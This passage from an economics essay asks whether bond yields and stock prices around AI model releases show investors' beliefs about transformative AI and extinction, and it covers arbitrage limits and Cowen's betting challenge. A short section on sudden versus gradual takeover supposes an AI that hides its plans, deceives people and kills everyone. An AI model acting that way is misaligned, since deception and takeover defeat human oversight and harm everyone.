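| 13 that lengthened AI timelines | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all 30 releases together, only the p-value from the permutation test with the 15-day window stays below 0.05. Even that result is weaker after correcting for the choice between two windows, which doubles its p-value to 0.078.

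The 30-day window takes in more unrelated news, which makes any real effect harder to see. The windows also overlap heavily. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to more than twice the trading days in the whole period, so most days fall within the windows of several releases. To handle this, Andrews and Farboodi assume that the effects of different releases add together, which they admit is an imperfect solution.

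### Releases that shortened AI timelines

A new model can also disappoint. To separate good news about AI progress from bad, Andrews and Farboodi looked at Metaculus forecasts of when the first general AI system would arrive. The median forecast moved to an earlier date around the time of 17 releases and to a later date around the time of the other 13.

Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that shortened timelines. For these releases, the permutation results remain significant after correction with both windows, as does the time-shift result with the 15-day window. Around the other 13, yields changed less, and by no more than chance could explain.

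This alone doesn't show that the groups differ, because 13 events may be too few to detect an effect. A more direct test is to rank all 30 releases by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved, and compare the rankings. With the 15-day window, they agreed fairly well. The correlation was 0.61 for the ten-year TIPS yield, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the corrected p-value across all 12 yields was 0.003. With the 30-day window, the correlation dropped to 0.22 and nothing was significant.

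These corrections account for the choice of bonds but not the choice of forecast. In the 2025 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi found that some Metaculus timelines moved earlier around model releases while others showed no effect, so using a different Metaculus question might have changed how the releases were sorted.

The falls in yields around the 17 releases hold up fairly well in other checks. Leaving out any single date, including the one just after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, makes little difference. Leaving out two or three dates can make the result statistically insignificant, though yields still fall. At long maturities, the result also holds with controls for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. It also holds when the fake dates come only from days with central bank meetings, technology conferences or major economic reports.

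Andrews and Farboodi found that neither Nvidia's shares nor the S&P 500 index of large US companies moved much differently around model releases than around random dates. The Nvidia result is puzzling because the company sells chips to several AI developers, so one might expect important AI news to affect its shares at least as much as government bonds.

It is also odd that good news lowered yields but bad news did not raise them. The 13 disappointing releases may not have been bad news overall. On another Metaculus question, the forecast probability that human-level AI will exist before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 encouraging releases and 0.5 points around the 13 disappointing ones. Nearly all of the increase came in 2022 and 2023, while the forecast still had room to rise.

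### What lower yields could mean

Andrews and Farboodi infer investors' beliefs from bond yields using a simple model based on the same ideas as the Ramsey rule. They apply it to *forward rates*, the interest rates that today's bond prices imply for future loans, in this case loans that begin in ten years. In the formula *r = ρ + h + σg*, a forward rate falls if investors expect less growth (*g*) or a lower extinction hazard (*h*).

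Greater uncertainty about growth could also lower forward rates, but uncertainty compounds over time, so it would lower them more for longer loans. Andrews and Farboodi found that forward rates fell by about the same amount for loans of every length from one to ten years. They concluded that uncertainty explained very little of the fall.

Yields fell by an average of 0.098 percentage points per release. If lower growth expectations explain the whole fall and *σ* is 2, the average release lowered the annual consumption growth investors expected by 0.049 points. If growth expectations did not change, the average release lowered the annual probability investors assigned to an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. A mixture of the two would explain the fall equally well.

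This doesn't show that investors became less afraid of extinction, because an "extreme outcome" in the model can be either extinction or a post-scarcity society. Investors may have lost some hope of a post-scarcity society while their fear of extinction stayed the same, or they may just have expected slower growth.

The ratio of ordinary Treasury prices to TIPS prices, which doesn't depend on the risk of extinction, gives a further reason for doubt. Around the releases, the ratio changed little for short maturities but rose for maturities of nine years or more, and the rise was more significant the longer the maturity. Investors had probably lowered their long-run inflation forecasts, and a change in the odds of an extreme outcome can't have been the only thing affecting bond prices.

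Lower expected inflation may have contributed to the fall in bond yields around AI model releases. It makes ordinary bonds more attractive compared with inflation-protected Treasury bonds (TIPS), but it doesn't explain why the real yields on TIPS fell as well. Less fear of extinction would explain that, but so would lower expected growth. Real yields could also have fallen because bondholders expect others to get the gains from AI, or because rich people save most of what they gain.

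### How the conclusion changed

The 2025 version covered fewer releases and relied more on the simple model. Its first draft, *Pricing Transformative AI*, reported an average fall of more than 12 basis points. By September 2025, Andrews and Farboodi reported a median fall of more than 10 basis points for most maturities, based on 15 releases from 2023 and 2024. They counted releases from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and stopped at the end of 2024 to avoid the tariff announcements and other changes in US economic policy that followed.

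Their model implied that each release reduced the annual probability of an extreme outcome by 0.208 points or, if *σ* is 2, expected growth by 0.104 points. Andrews and Farboodi wrote in the abstract that the falls in yields "correspond to downward revisions in expected consumption growth", a lower perceived chance of extreme outcomes, or both. Farboodi told MIT Sloan that investors might be worried about AI displacing workers, but said the study had no specific evidence for this.

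In the 2026 version, the estimated effects are less than half as large. Andrews and Farboodi also call some of the model's assumptions implausible. They treat its answer as one of several possible explanations and say they can't tell from their data which is right. In some of the other explanations, yields fall even though investors expect AI to raise growth.

Both versions conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because news about AI affects the prices of assets that have no direct connection with it. This is compatible with the 2023 argument that investors do not expect transformative AI soon. An investor who thinks it has a 5% chance of arriving within 20 years can still revise that estimate when a new model comes out.

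### Adding up the releases

The effect of one release is small, but the combined effect of 30 implies an implausibly large change in beliefs. If each release cut the annual probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points, all 30 cut it by 2.9 points. A probability can't fall below zero, so investors must have started with at least 2.9% a year, or almost 60% over 30 years, unless other news kept raising their estimate between releases. If growth is the explanation, investors lowered their forecasts of annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points, which is most of the 2% that people normally expect.

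Real yields nevertheless rose over roughly the same period, so other influences must have outweighed any falls caused by model releases. AI itself may be one of them. According to Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026), some fund managers think technology companies' borrowing pushes up long-term Treasury yields, because their new bonds compete with government debt for the same buyers.

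Christensen and Rudebusch found much smaller effects in a separate event study of 26 releases from the same list, which counted only the three trading days around each release. Their four estimates of the natural rate of interest fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points, or roughly one basis point per release. Shorter windows include less unrelated news but also miss the effect of anything investors learned earlier.

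They also corrected the release date of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 11 December 2024, seven weeks before the date that Andrews and Farboodi used. The mistake probably matters little, since leaving out any one release hardly changes their results.

### Open-weight and closed models

All the models in the main 2026 sample are closed, meaning that the companies don't release their *weights*, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it on their own computers. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) extended the 2025 study by comparing 24 closed releases with 23 open ones, including models from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

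Björkegren found that yields fell after closed releases and rose after open ones. Within 15 trading days of a closed release, 30-year Treasury yields were 13 to 18 basis points lower than at the start of the window, after allowing for the general trend. After an open release, they were 11 to 15 basis points higher. TIPS yields followed the same pattern, falling or rising by 7 to 10 basis points. When he combined all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero.

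This would solve the problem of the implausible total, because the releases might have had little net effect on investors' beliefs. But it makes it harder to interpret the falls in yields as responses to news about AI capabilities. Open and closed models use similar technology, and Metaculus forecasts of general AI moved similarly around releases of both. Open models tend to be less advanced, and many come from China, but Björkegren found that neither fact explained the difference.

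He suggests that investors may care about who will benefit. Open models could spread the gains beyond a few technology companies, and many more firms might borrow to build on them, which would raise interest rates. Investors might also think that open models are more likely to cause extinction, since users can remove their safeguards. That belief would raise yields, but so would higher expected growth.

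The evidence that yields rose after open releases is weaker than the evidence that they fell after closed ones. The p-values for the rise in 30-year Treasury yields range from 0.04 to 0.08, and when Björkegren used median changes instead, most of the rise was within the normal range for random dates. The difference between open and closed releases is more reliable and remains in most of his checks.

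Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that shortened AI timelines and releases that lengthened them, whereas such a difference is the main result of the 2026 version of the original study. The two findings may be compatible, because his sample mixes open and closed releases, whose effects could cancel out. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell around the releases that shortened timelines, but the result was less significant.

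### Safer government debt

Yields could also fall because investors think the US government has become a safer borrower. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that good news about AI has this effect. The government ultimately repays its debt from *primary surpluses*, the taxes it collects minus its spending on everything except interest. Faster growth raises tax revenue but does little to increase spending on programmes such as Medicare, which depends mainly on how many people turn 65.

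According to official budget estimates, if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year slower over a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue and saves only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth has the opposite effect and makes the debt easier to repay. One explanation for the fall in yields around AI releases is that investors expected more growth.

Kung, Lustig and Paron calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%, even after allowing for higher real interest rates. They estimate that Treasury yields would fall by about 70 basis points, although they use a figure of 101 elsewhere in the article. In the data they cite on 17 releases, the ten-year yield fell by nine basis points over 15 days. At 70 basis points per 0.1 percentage points of growth, each release would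 have to raise expected growth by only 0.013 percentage points to explain that fall. This is a much smaller change in beliefs than the simple model requires, and in the opposite direction.

Andrews and Farboodi used *credit default swaps*, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, to check whether yields fell because US debt had become safer. If it had, swaps on US debt should have become cheaper. But the price of five-year swaps mostly moved around the releases as it did around random dates, even though five-year bond yields fell.

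Corporate bonds also count against the fiscal explanation. If government debt became safer and corporate debt did not, the gap between their yields should have widened around good news. Instead, it narrowed slightly around the 17 releases that shortened timelines, though this could be due to chance, and widened around the other 13. This evidence is harder to interpret because AI news may also change how safe the companies are.

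The swap prices don't rule out every version of the explanation, because the swaps insure against default but not inflation. A government that borrows in its own currency can use inflation to reduce the real value of its debt. Kung, Lustig and Paron expect most of the fall in yields to come from lower expected inflation and a smaller *term premium*, the extra return that investors want for holding long-term bonds. The rise in the price of ordinary bonds relative to TIPS fits this account. So does the small effect that Christensen and Rudebusch found, because their estimates of the natural rate leave out the term premium.

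But another finding about expected inflation doesn't fit well with the fiscal explanation. Andrews and Farboodi found that expected inflation fell at every maturity around the 13 releases that lengthened timelines, when, on the fiscal explanation, worse prospects for growth should have raised it. If AI news did make government debt safer, that effect could have hidden a growing fear of extinction, because safer debt would lower yields while the fear would raise them.

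## The objection that nobody can collect on extinction

The studies of yields around AI releases assume that investors who fear extinction will act on that fear. Cowen has for years asked people who say they expect an AI catastrophe why they don't seem to act on it. In *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, he asked why they were not *short* the market, meaning positioned to profit if share prices fall. He listed ten replies that he considered mistakes, including that nobody needs money if the world is ending and that the end might come too suddenly for anyone to profit. Cowen answered that prices would fall once people recognised that doom might be coming, rather than when it arrived.

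Cowen later suggested a specific trade, buying put options, in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026). A *put option* gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price until a certain date. If that price is far below today's share price, the option is cheap and pays off only in a crash. Cowen proposed spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on such options and leaving the rest of one's money invested as usual. Anyone who was wrong could think of the cost as a mistaken insurance policy. He suspects that people who refuse don't believe, deep down, that AI will be so bad.

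Chow and colleagues issue a similar challenge using government bonds. Anyone who thinks other investors will come to expect transformative AI can short long-term bonds now, before yields rise. The short-seller gains what the bonds lose, which depends on their *duration*, roughly the percentage by which a bond's price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. By this measure, a fund with a duration of 20 would lose about 60% if yields rose by three points. The actual loss would be smaller because bonds become less sensitive as yields rise. For example, a single payment due in 20 years loses about 44% of its value when its yield goes from 1.6% to 4.6%. At least one prominent believer, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, wrote publicly that he was short 30-year government bonds.

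The usual objection is that nobody can collect on extinction, which can mean three things. The first is that no contract can pay out after everyone is dead, which is why some bets pay the pessimist upfront. The second is that no trader could profit before extinction, but one could if prices moved early enough. The third is that people who expect extinction gain nothing by acting on that belief, which is wrong because they can benefit from spending or borrowing now, even if prices never move.

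### Profiting before the end

Suppose a trader shorts a long-term bond fund. If other investors come to share the trader's fears, yields rise and the position gains 60%. If nothing much happens, the position loses 30%, because yields drift down or it is expensive to keep open. If everyone dies before prices move, the position's result doesn't matter. The table shows two traders who disagree about the odds.

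| | Repricing comes first (gain of 60%) | Neither repricing nor doom (loss of 30%) | Doom comes first (no result that matters) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader A | 20% | 30% | 50% | 3% gain |
| Trader B | 10% | 40% | 50% | 6% loss |

For trader A, a 20% chance of gaining 60% is worth 12%, and a 30% chance of losing 30% costs 9%. For trader B, the gain is worth 6% and the loss costs 12%.

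The traders are equally afraid of dying before they can collect, but they disagree about whether other investors will become afraid in time. The trade makes money on average whenever repricing is more than half as likely as the uneventful outcome, whatever the chance of extinction. Someone who thought extinction was impossible but gave repricing a 40% chance would expect to gain 6% and would want the same position as trader A. A short position in bonds is therefore poor evidence that an investor expects to die.

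Trader A's 3% gain is also a generous estimate. If investors reprice because they think they have two years to live, the winnings are worth less than money usually is. Valuing the winnings at half turns the gain into a 3% loss. In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), Cowen answers that anyone with charitable aims could send the profits to Somalia to relieve suffering in the years that remain.

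The calculation also assumes that the trader loses nothing if doom comes first. Cowen makes this point in favour of put options in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), arguing that someone who buys them out of savings and then dies suddenly has not consumed any less. But they could have spent the savings on something they wanted. If missing that chance is a loss to trader A worth even 10% of the stake when doom comes first, the expected gain of 3% becomes an expected loss of 2%.

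### Which prices would move

Many people who fear AI expect share prices to rise before anything terrible happens. The journalist Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes on Marginal Revolution, thinks AI will most likely boost the economy enormously but might kill everyone. Shorting shares would lose money in a boom and be pointless if everyone died.

Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him optimistic investment advice. They told him to buy Nvidia shares, and some recommend *call options*, which pay off if the market rises rapidly. They think AI will become extraordinarily powerful and may then cause extinction, and the first part matters more for an investor. The opposite view is that AI is a bubble. Yglesias finds it slightly embarrassing that investors worried about AI safety are so hard to tell apart from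 optimists.

Cowen replies that believers can hold shares and also buy put options. They can, but whether the options are worth buying depends on their price. Suppose $5,000 buys a year's options that would pay $100,000 in a crash. On average, they make money only if the chance of a crash is above 5% a year. Someone who puts that chance at 3%, counting crashes from every cause, expects to get back $3,000. They could refuse the options and still believe there was a 50% chance of sudden extinction, because the options would pay nothing in that case. Buying them might make sense as insurance, since money is worth more after a crash, but not for someone who mainly fears extinction.

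Cowen has a better case against people who predict visible disasters first. If they say a crash is likely and haven't looked up what options cost, their prediction is probably not very serious. But they also need to choose the right trade, because shorting bonds and buying puts on shares can give opposite results:

| What happens first | Short position in long-term bonds | Put options on shares |
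|---|---|---|
| Investors come to expect extinction | Gains | Gain |
| A crisis that people expect to survive | Probably loses, as investors buy bonds for safety | Gain |
| An AI boom | Gains if interest rates rise | Usually expire worthless |
| Extinction without warning | No result that matters | No result that matters |

### Sudden and gradual takeover

The chance of repricing depends mostly on how an AI takeover would happen. If AI systems caused a series of worsening accidents over five years, some investors would probably become frightened while they could still sell to others. But if one system concealed its plans and killed everyone in a day, investors would have no warning that gave them time to sell.

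Chow and colleagues associate the sudden version, often called "foom", with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. They accept it as a reason not to bet on rising rates, but argue that anyone who refuses the bet for this reason has to accept a specific story in which AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful very fast, and also be very sceptical about the forces that push markets to absorb information.

The two beliefs are less independent than this suggests. Traders act early on information because they expect others to agree with them later. When a drug company's trial fails, for example, everyone accepts the result within minutes, and anyone who sold the shares beforehand benefits. Extinction leaves nobody to agree, so without convincing warnings, even a trader who knows exactly what is coming has no reason to push prices in the right direction. Believing in a sudden takeover is therefore already a reason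 to doubt that markets would foresee it, even for someone who thinks markets are good at pricing almost everything else.

According to Marginal Revolution, many of the pessimists Cowen debated at a conference in Berkeley insisted that the end would be a complete surprise because AI would deceive people. Cowen objected that they were predicting their arguments would never persuade any more investors, however much evidence came in over the next 20 years. He asked why, in that case, they were so sure themselves.

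This is a fair question for anyone who claims to have strong evidence. But convincing a few people would not be enough to change market prices. The arguments could persuade millions without reaching those who own most of the world's bonds, and the people persuaded would also have to change how they save or invest. A person might also fear sudden extinction because of a general argument about how AI systems could behave, without expecting any event that would convince a bond trader. Cowen finds the position absurd, though he concedes on Marginal Revolution that it is not self-contradictory in a narrow sense.

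The blogger behind Strange Loop Canon first sided with Cowen, arguing that people who don't bet must believe they can't convince anyone else in time. He later accepted that someone who can't say what will happen, or when, has very little to bet on. He recommends that such people try to change minds through podcasts, articles and books instead. He also thinks that a belief in AI takeover without any warning is unfalsifiable, so a believer who uses it to avoid Cowen's challenge gives up the chance of being proved right.

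### Spending and borrowing now

Someone who expects extinction can benefit by spending money beforehand, even if prices never move. Chow and colleagues give the example of a person who thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and otherwise expects the same income as this year. If this person borrows $10 at a zero interest rate, they expect to repay $5 on average, because they repay nothing if humanity is extinct. They stop wanting to borrow only when the rate reaches 100%. At that rate they would owe $20 if they survived, which is $10 on average.

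In general, if *P* is the chance of extinction before the loan is due, the break-even interest rate is

*r = P ÷ (1 − P)*

This rate applies only to the first few dollars. Each further dollar borrowed adds less to this year's enjoyment and takes more from next year's if the borrower survives. If the person earns $50,000 a year, *σ* is 1 and they are not impatient, the best amount to borrow is:

| Interest rate | Best amount to borrow |
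|---|---|
| 0% | $16,700 |
| 10% | $13,600 |
| 50% | $5,600 |
| 100% | nothing |

Even someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction next year should borrow only a third of a year's income at zero interest. They also have to find a lender, and few banks offer large unsecured loans to people who think they may not live to repay them. Saving less is easier, because a worker can stop paying into a pension without anyone's agreement.

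Some people say they have stopped saving for retirement because of AI, but such behaviour is hard to interpret. A reader of Strange Loop Canon remarked that people have long invented excuses for not saving.

Chow and colleagues suggest borrowing for philanthropy, particularly for AI safety research. They call this "impatient philanthropy", after the economist Philip Trammell's idea of "patient philanthropy", in which donors who care equally about all generations invest their money and give away a larger sum much later. If donors expect transformative AI soon, they have an incentive to borrow and give now instead. A single person soon runs out of good ways to spend money on themselves, but a research field can use far more, and the research might make extinction less likely.

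Chow and colleagues advise philanthropists to compare the market interest rate with their own discount rate, including the risk of extinction, and to borrow if the market rate is lower. For example, a foundation that sees a 20% chance of extinction within ten years should discount the future by an extra 2.2 percentage points a year. If it could borrow at the US government's rate and had no other reason to give early, borrowing would have made sense at the end of 2022, when the ten-year real yield was 1.6%, but not in November 2026, when it was 2.91%. In practice the foundation would pay a higher rate than the government, but it might also have a reason to give early if it thinks safety research is most useful before dangerous AI exists.

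### Why one informed investor can't move interest rates

If believers gain by spending more, interest rates should rise when there are enough of them. Critics of the 2023 argument on the Effective Altruism Forum accept this but deny that well-informed investors could raise rates. An investor who is sure that AI will soon kill everyone, or make everyone rich, gains nothing from a position that pays off when money has lost its value. Such an investor can only consume more, and no individual can consume enough to affect the world's supply of savings. The critics estimate that tens of millions of people would have to change their behaviour for rates to rise.

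In other markets, a few informed people can correct a price because they can bet far more than they would ever spend. A fund manager who controls $10 billion and thinks a company's shares are too cheap can buy hundreds of millions of dollars' worth, and values each extra dollar of profit as much as the last. Suppose the same manager becomes certain that everyone will die in five years, and that nobody else will realise it in time. The sensible response is to spend more now, for example by retiring and travelling. An extra $5 million of spending a year is about 0.00003% of the $17 trillion of privately held Treasury debt, which is too little to move interest rates noticeably.

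Chow and colleagues doubt that professional traders would overlook such a large opportunity to profit from rising interest rates. The debt they consider had an average duration of about four years, so a three-percentage-point rise in rates would reduce its value by 12%, or roughly $2 trillion. For bonds with more than ten years to run, they estimate a loss of about $1 trillion. But traders can earn this money only if rates rise while they are alive to spend it, so they have a good reason to study whether other investors will become frightened, but no reason to study an extinction that nobody will see coming.

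The LessWrong reader who trusted relative share prices more than interest rates also argued, in the same comment on the appendix by Chow and colleagues, that no analyst will be paid to find out whether the probability of extinction is 1% or 10%. The reader accepted that some financial advisers would speak up if extinction were obviously near. The reader also said they didn't know much about the subject and had stated the argument more strongly than they believed it.

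The way trading firms work gives this objection some support, because traders can know the arguments about AI well without having any reason to trade on them. Under the original post by Chow and colleagues, one commenter doubted that traders had any probability of transformative AI in mind when they set prices. Others replied that plenty of people at the trading firm Jane Street read LessWrong, and that the firm had hosted a debate about sudden AI takeover. But another commenter said that nobody there was making bets on interest rates that might take years to pay off.

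### What ordinary savers could do together

Interest rates depend on households as well as professionals. In the earlier example of someone with $100,000 to spend over two years, a 10% chance of extinction after the first year made it best to spend about $2,600 more in that year. If 100 million households in that position all tried to do this, they would withdraw about $260 billion of savings. Each household gains from its own spending, so they don't need to coordinate, find a clever trade, or sell anything to a more frightened buyer later.

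This is a good answer to the claim that expectations of extinction could never raise interest rates. It also explains how a short-seller can profit without finding a greater fool. Bond prices can fall because people want to sell their bonds and spend the money while they can.

But the households have to know about the risk, and each has little reason to find out. In the same example, adjusting to a 10% risk was worth only about $70 a year in extra spending. Learning that the risk is 10% rather than 1% can't be worth more than that to any one household, which would barely compensate for an afternoon spent reading about AI. For all 100 million households together, the same information could be worth up to $7 billion a year. But nobody can easily collect that sum, so nobody has a commercial reason to do the research for them.

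Savers would not need to research the danger if it were public and undisputed. If astronomers announced that an asteroid had a 50% chance of destroying the Earth in ten years, savers would hear about it, and interest rates should rise even if no trader had anticipated the news. Experts disagree far more about AI, so savers have to decide whom to believe, and most have little to gain from deciding carefully.

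Interest rates are therefore better evidence of what savers commonly believe about extinction than of what the best-informed investors know. The 2023 argument still supports the conclusion that investors as a whole are not acting as though they expect to die soon. The objection weakens the inference from investors' beliefs to the real chance of extinction more, because that inference depends on somebody having had a reason to estimate that chance.

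The objection does much less to weaken the inference from low interest rates that traders don't expect an AI boom. People would survive a boom, and growth would probably show up in company profits and economic statistics before everyone was too rich to care about more money. A trader who foresaw the boom could short bonds, wait for others to notice and spend the winnings, even if the money mattered less by then.

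## Limits to arbitrage when a minority expects transformative AI

A trader who foresees an AI boom can expect to be alive when other investors notice it. But the trader may run out of money before then, or belong to a group too small to affect the price. These obstacles are examples of *limits to arbitrage*, the costs, risks and shortages of capital that stop informed traders from correcting a wrong price. If a well-informed minority can't move long-term bond yields, low yields show only that the majority is unconvinced.

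### The money at stake

The case for trusting bond prices starts with how much money traders could make if those prices were wrong. Chow and colleagues estimate that holders of US Treasury debt would lose about $1 trillion if long-term rates rose by three percentage points. That is 55%, rounded down, of the $2 trillion they would lose if rates rose that much at every maturity. Bonds with more than ten years to run account for 55% of the market's sensitivity to interest rates.

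However, short-sellers could gain far less than bondholders would lose. To gain as much, they would have to borrow and sell every long-term Treasury bond at today's prices, and their own selling would push those prices down first. A fund that shorted $1 billion of bonds with a duration of 20 would make at most $600 million. That is more than enough to pay for some research on AI, so the estimate shows that traders have a reason to look into the question, but not that those who reach the right answer could correct the price.

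After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, investors singled out Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, months before an official inquiry blamed a faulty seal in one of them. As with lithium shares after the bomb tests, the market uncovered a hidden fact. But Morton Thiokol and the lithium producers each made up a tiny part of the stock market, so a few well-informed traders could move their share prices. Those traders also met little resistance, because hardly anyone had bet on the bomb containing some other metal. The market for long-term government bonds is thousands of times larger, and most of the people trading in it are thinking about inflation.

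In February 2026 Citrini, a financial research firm, published an essay, written as if in June 2028, describing an economy in which AI had replaced office workers and consumer spending had collapsed. Share prices fell at about the time the essay spread, and some people blamed it. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin took this as a sign of how far ahead investors look. But it could equally suggest that they had not been looking ahead, since a piece of fiction should not have moved prices that already reflected everything public about AI.

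### Losing money before being right

If a bond has a duration of 20 and its yield falls by one percentage point, its price rises by about 20% and a short-seller loses that much. With three times leverage, a trader who put up $100 and shorted $300 of bonds would lose about $60. The trader would have $40 left and owe bonds worth $360. The broker would probably demand more cash, and a trader who had none would have to close the position at a loss. A fall of about 1.7 points would wipe out the whole $100. The US 30-year real yield moved by more than that in 2022, although it rose, which benefits short-sellers.

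Chow and colleagues mention this danger, but they also describe a fund that bets against bonds with three times leverage as offering a "mouth-watering" return of 162% if rates rose by three points. Readers of their post pointed out that such funds don't work that way over long periods. The fund resets its leverage every day, so it loses money when prices go up and down but end where they started. Suppose bond prices rise by 2% one day and return to their starting level the next. The fund loses 6% and then gains 5.9% on what is left, so it ends about 0.5% down. After 50 such pairs of days, it would be down 21%, with bond prices unchanged. When prices move steadily in one direction, the daily reset helps. In 2022 one triple-leveraged short fund gained 150%, while an ordinary fund of long-term Treasury bonds lost 31%. But by one reader's reckoning, the same short fund lost about 85% over the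 ten years to January 2023, even with the 2022 gain included.

Waiting also costs money. Short-sellers pay the interest on the bonds they borrowed and earn interest only on the cash from selling them. Two readers of the post estimated this cost for ordinary 30-year bonds in early 2023. The bonds yielded about 3.5%, and traders expected cash to earn an average of about 2.9% over the following 30 years, so the position would cost 0.6% a year. If yields rose by two points over 20 years, a short position with a duration of 20 would gain 40%, or 2% a year, which leaves 1.4% a year after the cost of waiting. If the same rise took only five years, the return would be 7.4% a year. The trade therefore appeals only to someone who is confident about when other investors will change their minds.

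Most large traders manage other people's money. As Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny showed in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), clients can't easily tell whether a manager who has lost money was wrong or merely early, so they tend to withdraw their savings. The manager then has to close positions just when the price is furthest from its correct level.

Suppose a fund with $100 million expects yields to rise and shorts $100 million of bonds with a duration of 20. Yields first fall by a point, so the fund loses $20 million, and nervous clients withdraw half of what remains. Yields then rise by three points, as the manager predicted. The fund earns $24 million on its remaining $40 million, for an overall profit of $4 million. It would have made $28 million if its clients had stayed. A manager who foresees such withdrawals will take a smaller position at the start, which will move bond prices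 less.

Bradford De Long, Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann had reached a related result in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (1990). *Noise traders* are people who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to an asset's worth. Because their moods are unpredictable, a price that is wrong today may be more wrong next year. An informed trader who might have to sell by then takes a risk in betting against them, even if the asset's worth is certain. In the bond market, a similar risk can arise without noise traders. A recession could lower yields for two years, and a trader who had shorted bonds because of AI would lose money even if the view on AI was correct.

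Traders who bet on AI doom can also lose their jobs. In a comment on *AGI and the EMH*, a 2023 post by Chow and colleagues about artificial general intelligence and the efficient market hypothesis, one reader imagined a bond trader who has just heard the case for doom. If the case is right, the trader dies without profiting, and if it is wrong, the trader gets fired for an embarrassing bet. The reader added that a few traders foresaw the 2008 financial crisis and made fortunes, but had too little money to move the wider market before it happened.

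Another commenter, who said they traded interest rates for a large hedge fund, agreed that nobody in their market talked about AI causing a huge increase in growth. But they thought this silence was not evidence about how likely such growth was. Bond traders, they said, don't look more than a year or two ahead, even at events with a known date, such as a contentious election, because too much else can happen first. They also expected the US central bank to fight any speculative rise in rates, since expensive loans would damage the economy long before AI improved it. The bank could cut short-term rates and buy bonds without limit, so traders who had shorted bonds would lose money.

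This is one anonymous person's account from early 2023, and it probably goes too far. A central bank couldn't hold interest rates down for decades during a real boom, because that would cause inflation, but it could do so for long enough to ruin an investor with three times leverage. If professionals only look two years ahead, a 30-year yield reflects much less thought about the 2040s than you would expect from its name.

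### How much capital a belief needs

In one simple case, a price is exactly the wealth-weighted average of investors' beliefs. Suppose investors can buy a ticket that pays $1 if, within five years, most bondholders come to expect transformative AI, and another that pays $1 if they don't. People would still be alive to spend the money, and assume it is worth the same to them either way. Investors with logarithmic utility divide their wealth between the tickets according to the probabilities they believe in. If 2% of the capital belongs to people who give the event a 50% chance, and the rest belongs to people who give it 1%, the first ticket costs

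*(2% × 50%) + (98% × 1%) = 1.98%*

of a dollar, or about 2 cents.

To the believers, the ticket looks 25 times too cheap, but they don't spend everything on it. A believer with $100 puts $50 into each ticket. If the event happens, the believer ends up with about $2,500, and if it doesn't, with $51. Buying more of the first ticket would mean risking poverty on what the believer considers the toss of a coin. The price therefore stays close to what the majority thinks, and it rises only as fast as the believers' share of the money:

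| Share of capital held by believers | Price of the ticket |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0 cents |
| 10% | 5.9 cents |
| 20% | 10.8 cents |
| 50% | 25.5 cents |

The smallest of these groups would barely move bond yields. In the 2023 model, a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds half a percentage point to the 30-year real rate. If the market priced in a 2% chance, the rate would rise by about a tenth of a point, and yields can move that much in a day or two.

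After five uneventful years, the believers have lost about half their money, and their share of all capital has fallen from 2% to 1%. The next ticket then costs only 1.5 cents, even if nobody has changed their mind. That is reasonable if the believers were wrong, but if they were only early, the people with the best forecast now have less money to bet.

This arithmetic was central to an argument in the comments on the 2023 post. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote that most people, including most rich and influential people, did not expect human-level AI within 30 years. He argued that anyone who already knew this should learn nothing from low interest rates, which would only show again that the belief was unpopular. Halperin strongly disagreed, saying that markets are efficient because the best-informed traders have the most to gain from trading, and that this doesn't depend on how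 many people share their view. He agreed with another reader that lithium was a good example, since share prices had reflected something most investors didn't know.

Shah then asked how it could work in practice. If most hedge fund managers, bankers and billionaires thought human-level AI was far away, they would take the other side of every trade Chow and colleagues recommended, and they had more money. Another commenter thought that people who expected such AI soon and invested accordingly had less than $1 trillion, and that even $1 trillion could buy only a small part of the chip, cloud computing and AI industries at current prices.

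The same commenter had won money by betting that Donald Trump would not overturn the 2020 election result. The odds had been wrong for a while because Trump's supporters were betting more than well-informed people were. Halperin answered that government bond markets rarely offer easy profits and are vastly larger than election markets, some of which cap each bet at a few hundred dollars. The commenter replied that election markets without caps had been wrong too.

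Halperin also pointed out that prices can change without much trading. If sceptics think a buyer knows something, they will raise their asking price instead of selling at the current price. This works well for a small company, where sudden heavy buying is suspicious, but badly for Treasury bonds, because nobody can tell whether a particular seller is worried about AI, inflation or the government's budget.

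Shah's point is therefore stronger for long-term bonds than for shares in lithium producers. Low yields are still evidence that the owners of most of the world's capital don't secretly expect an AI boom within ten years, because they would find it hard to act on that expectation without raising interest rates. But yields are very weak evidence of whether a minority with 2% or even 5% of the capital has a good reason to disagree.

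### Why believers buy shares instead

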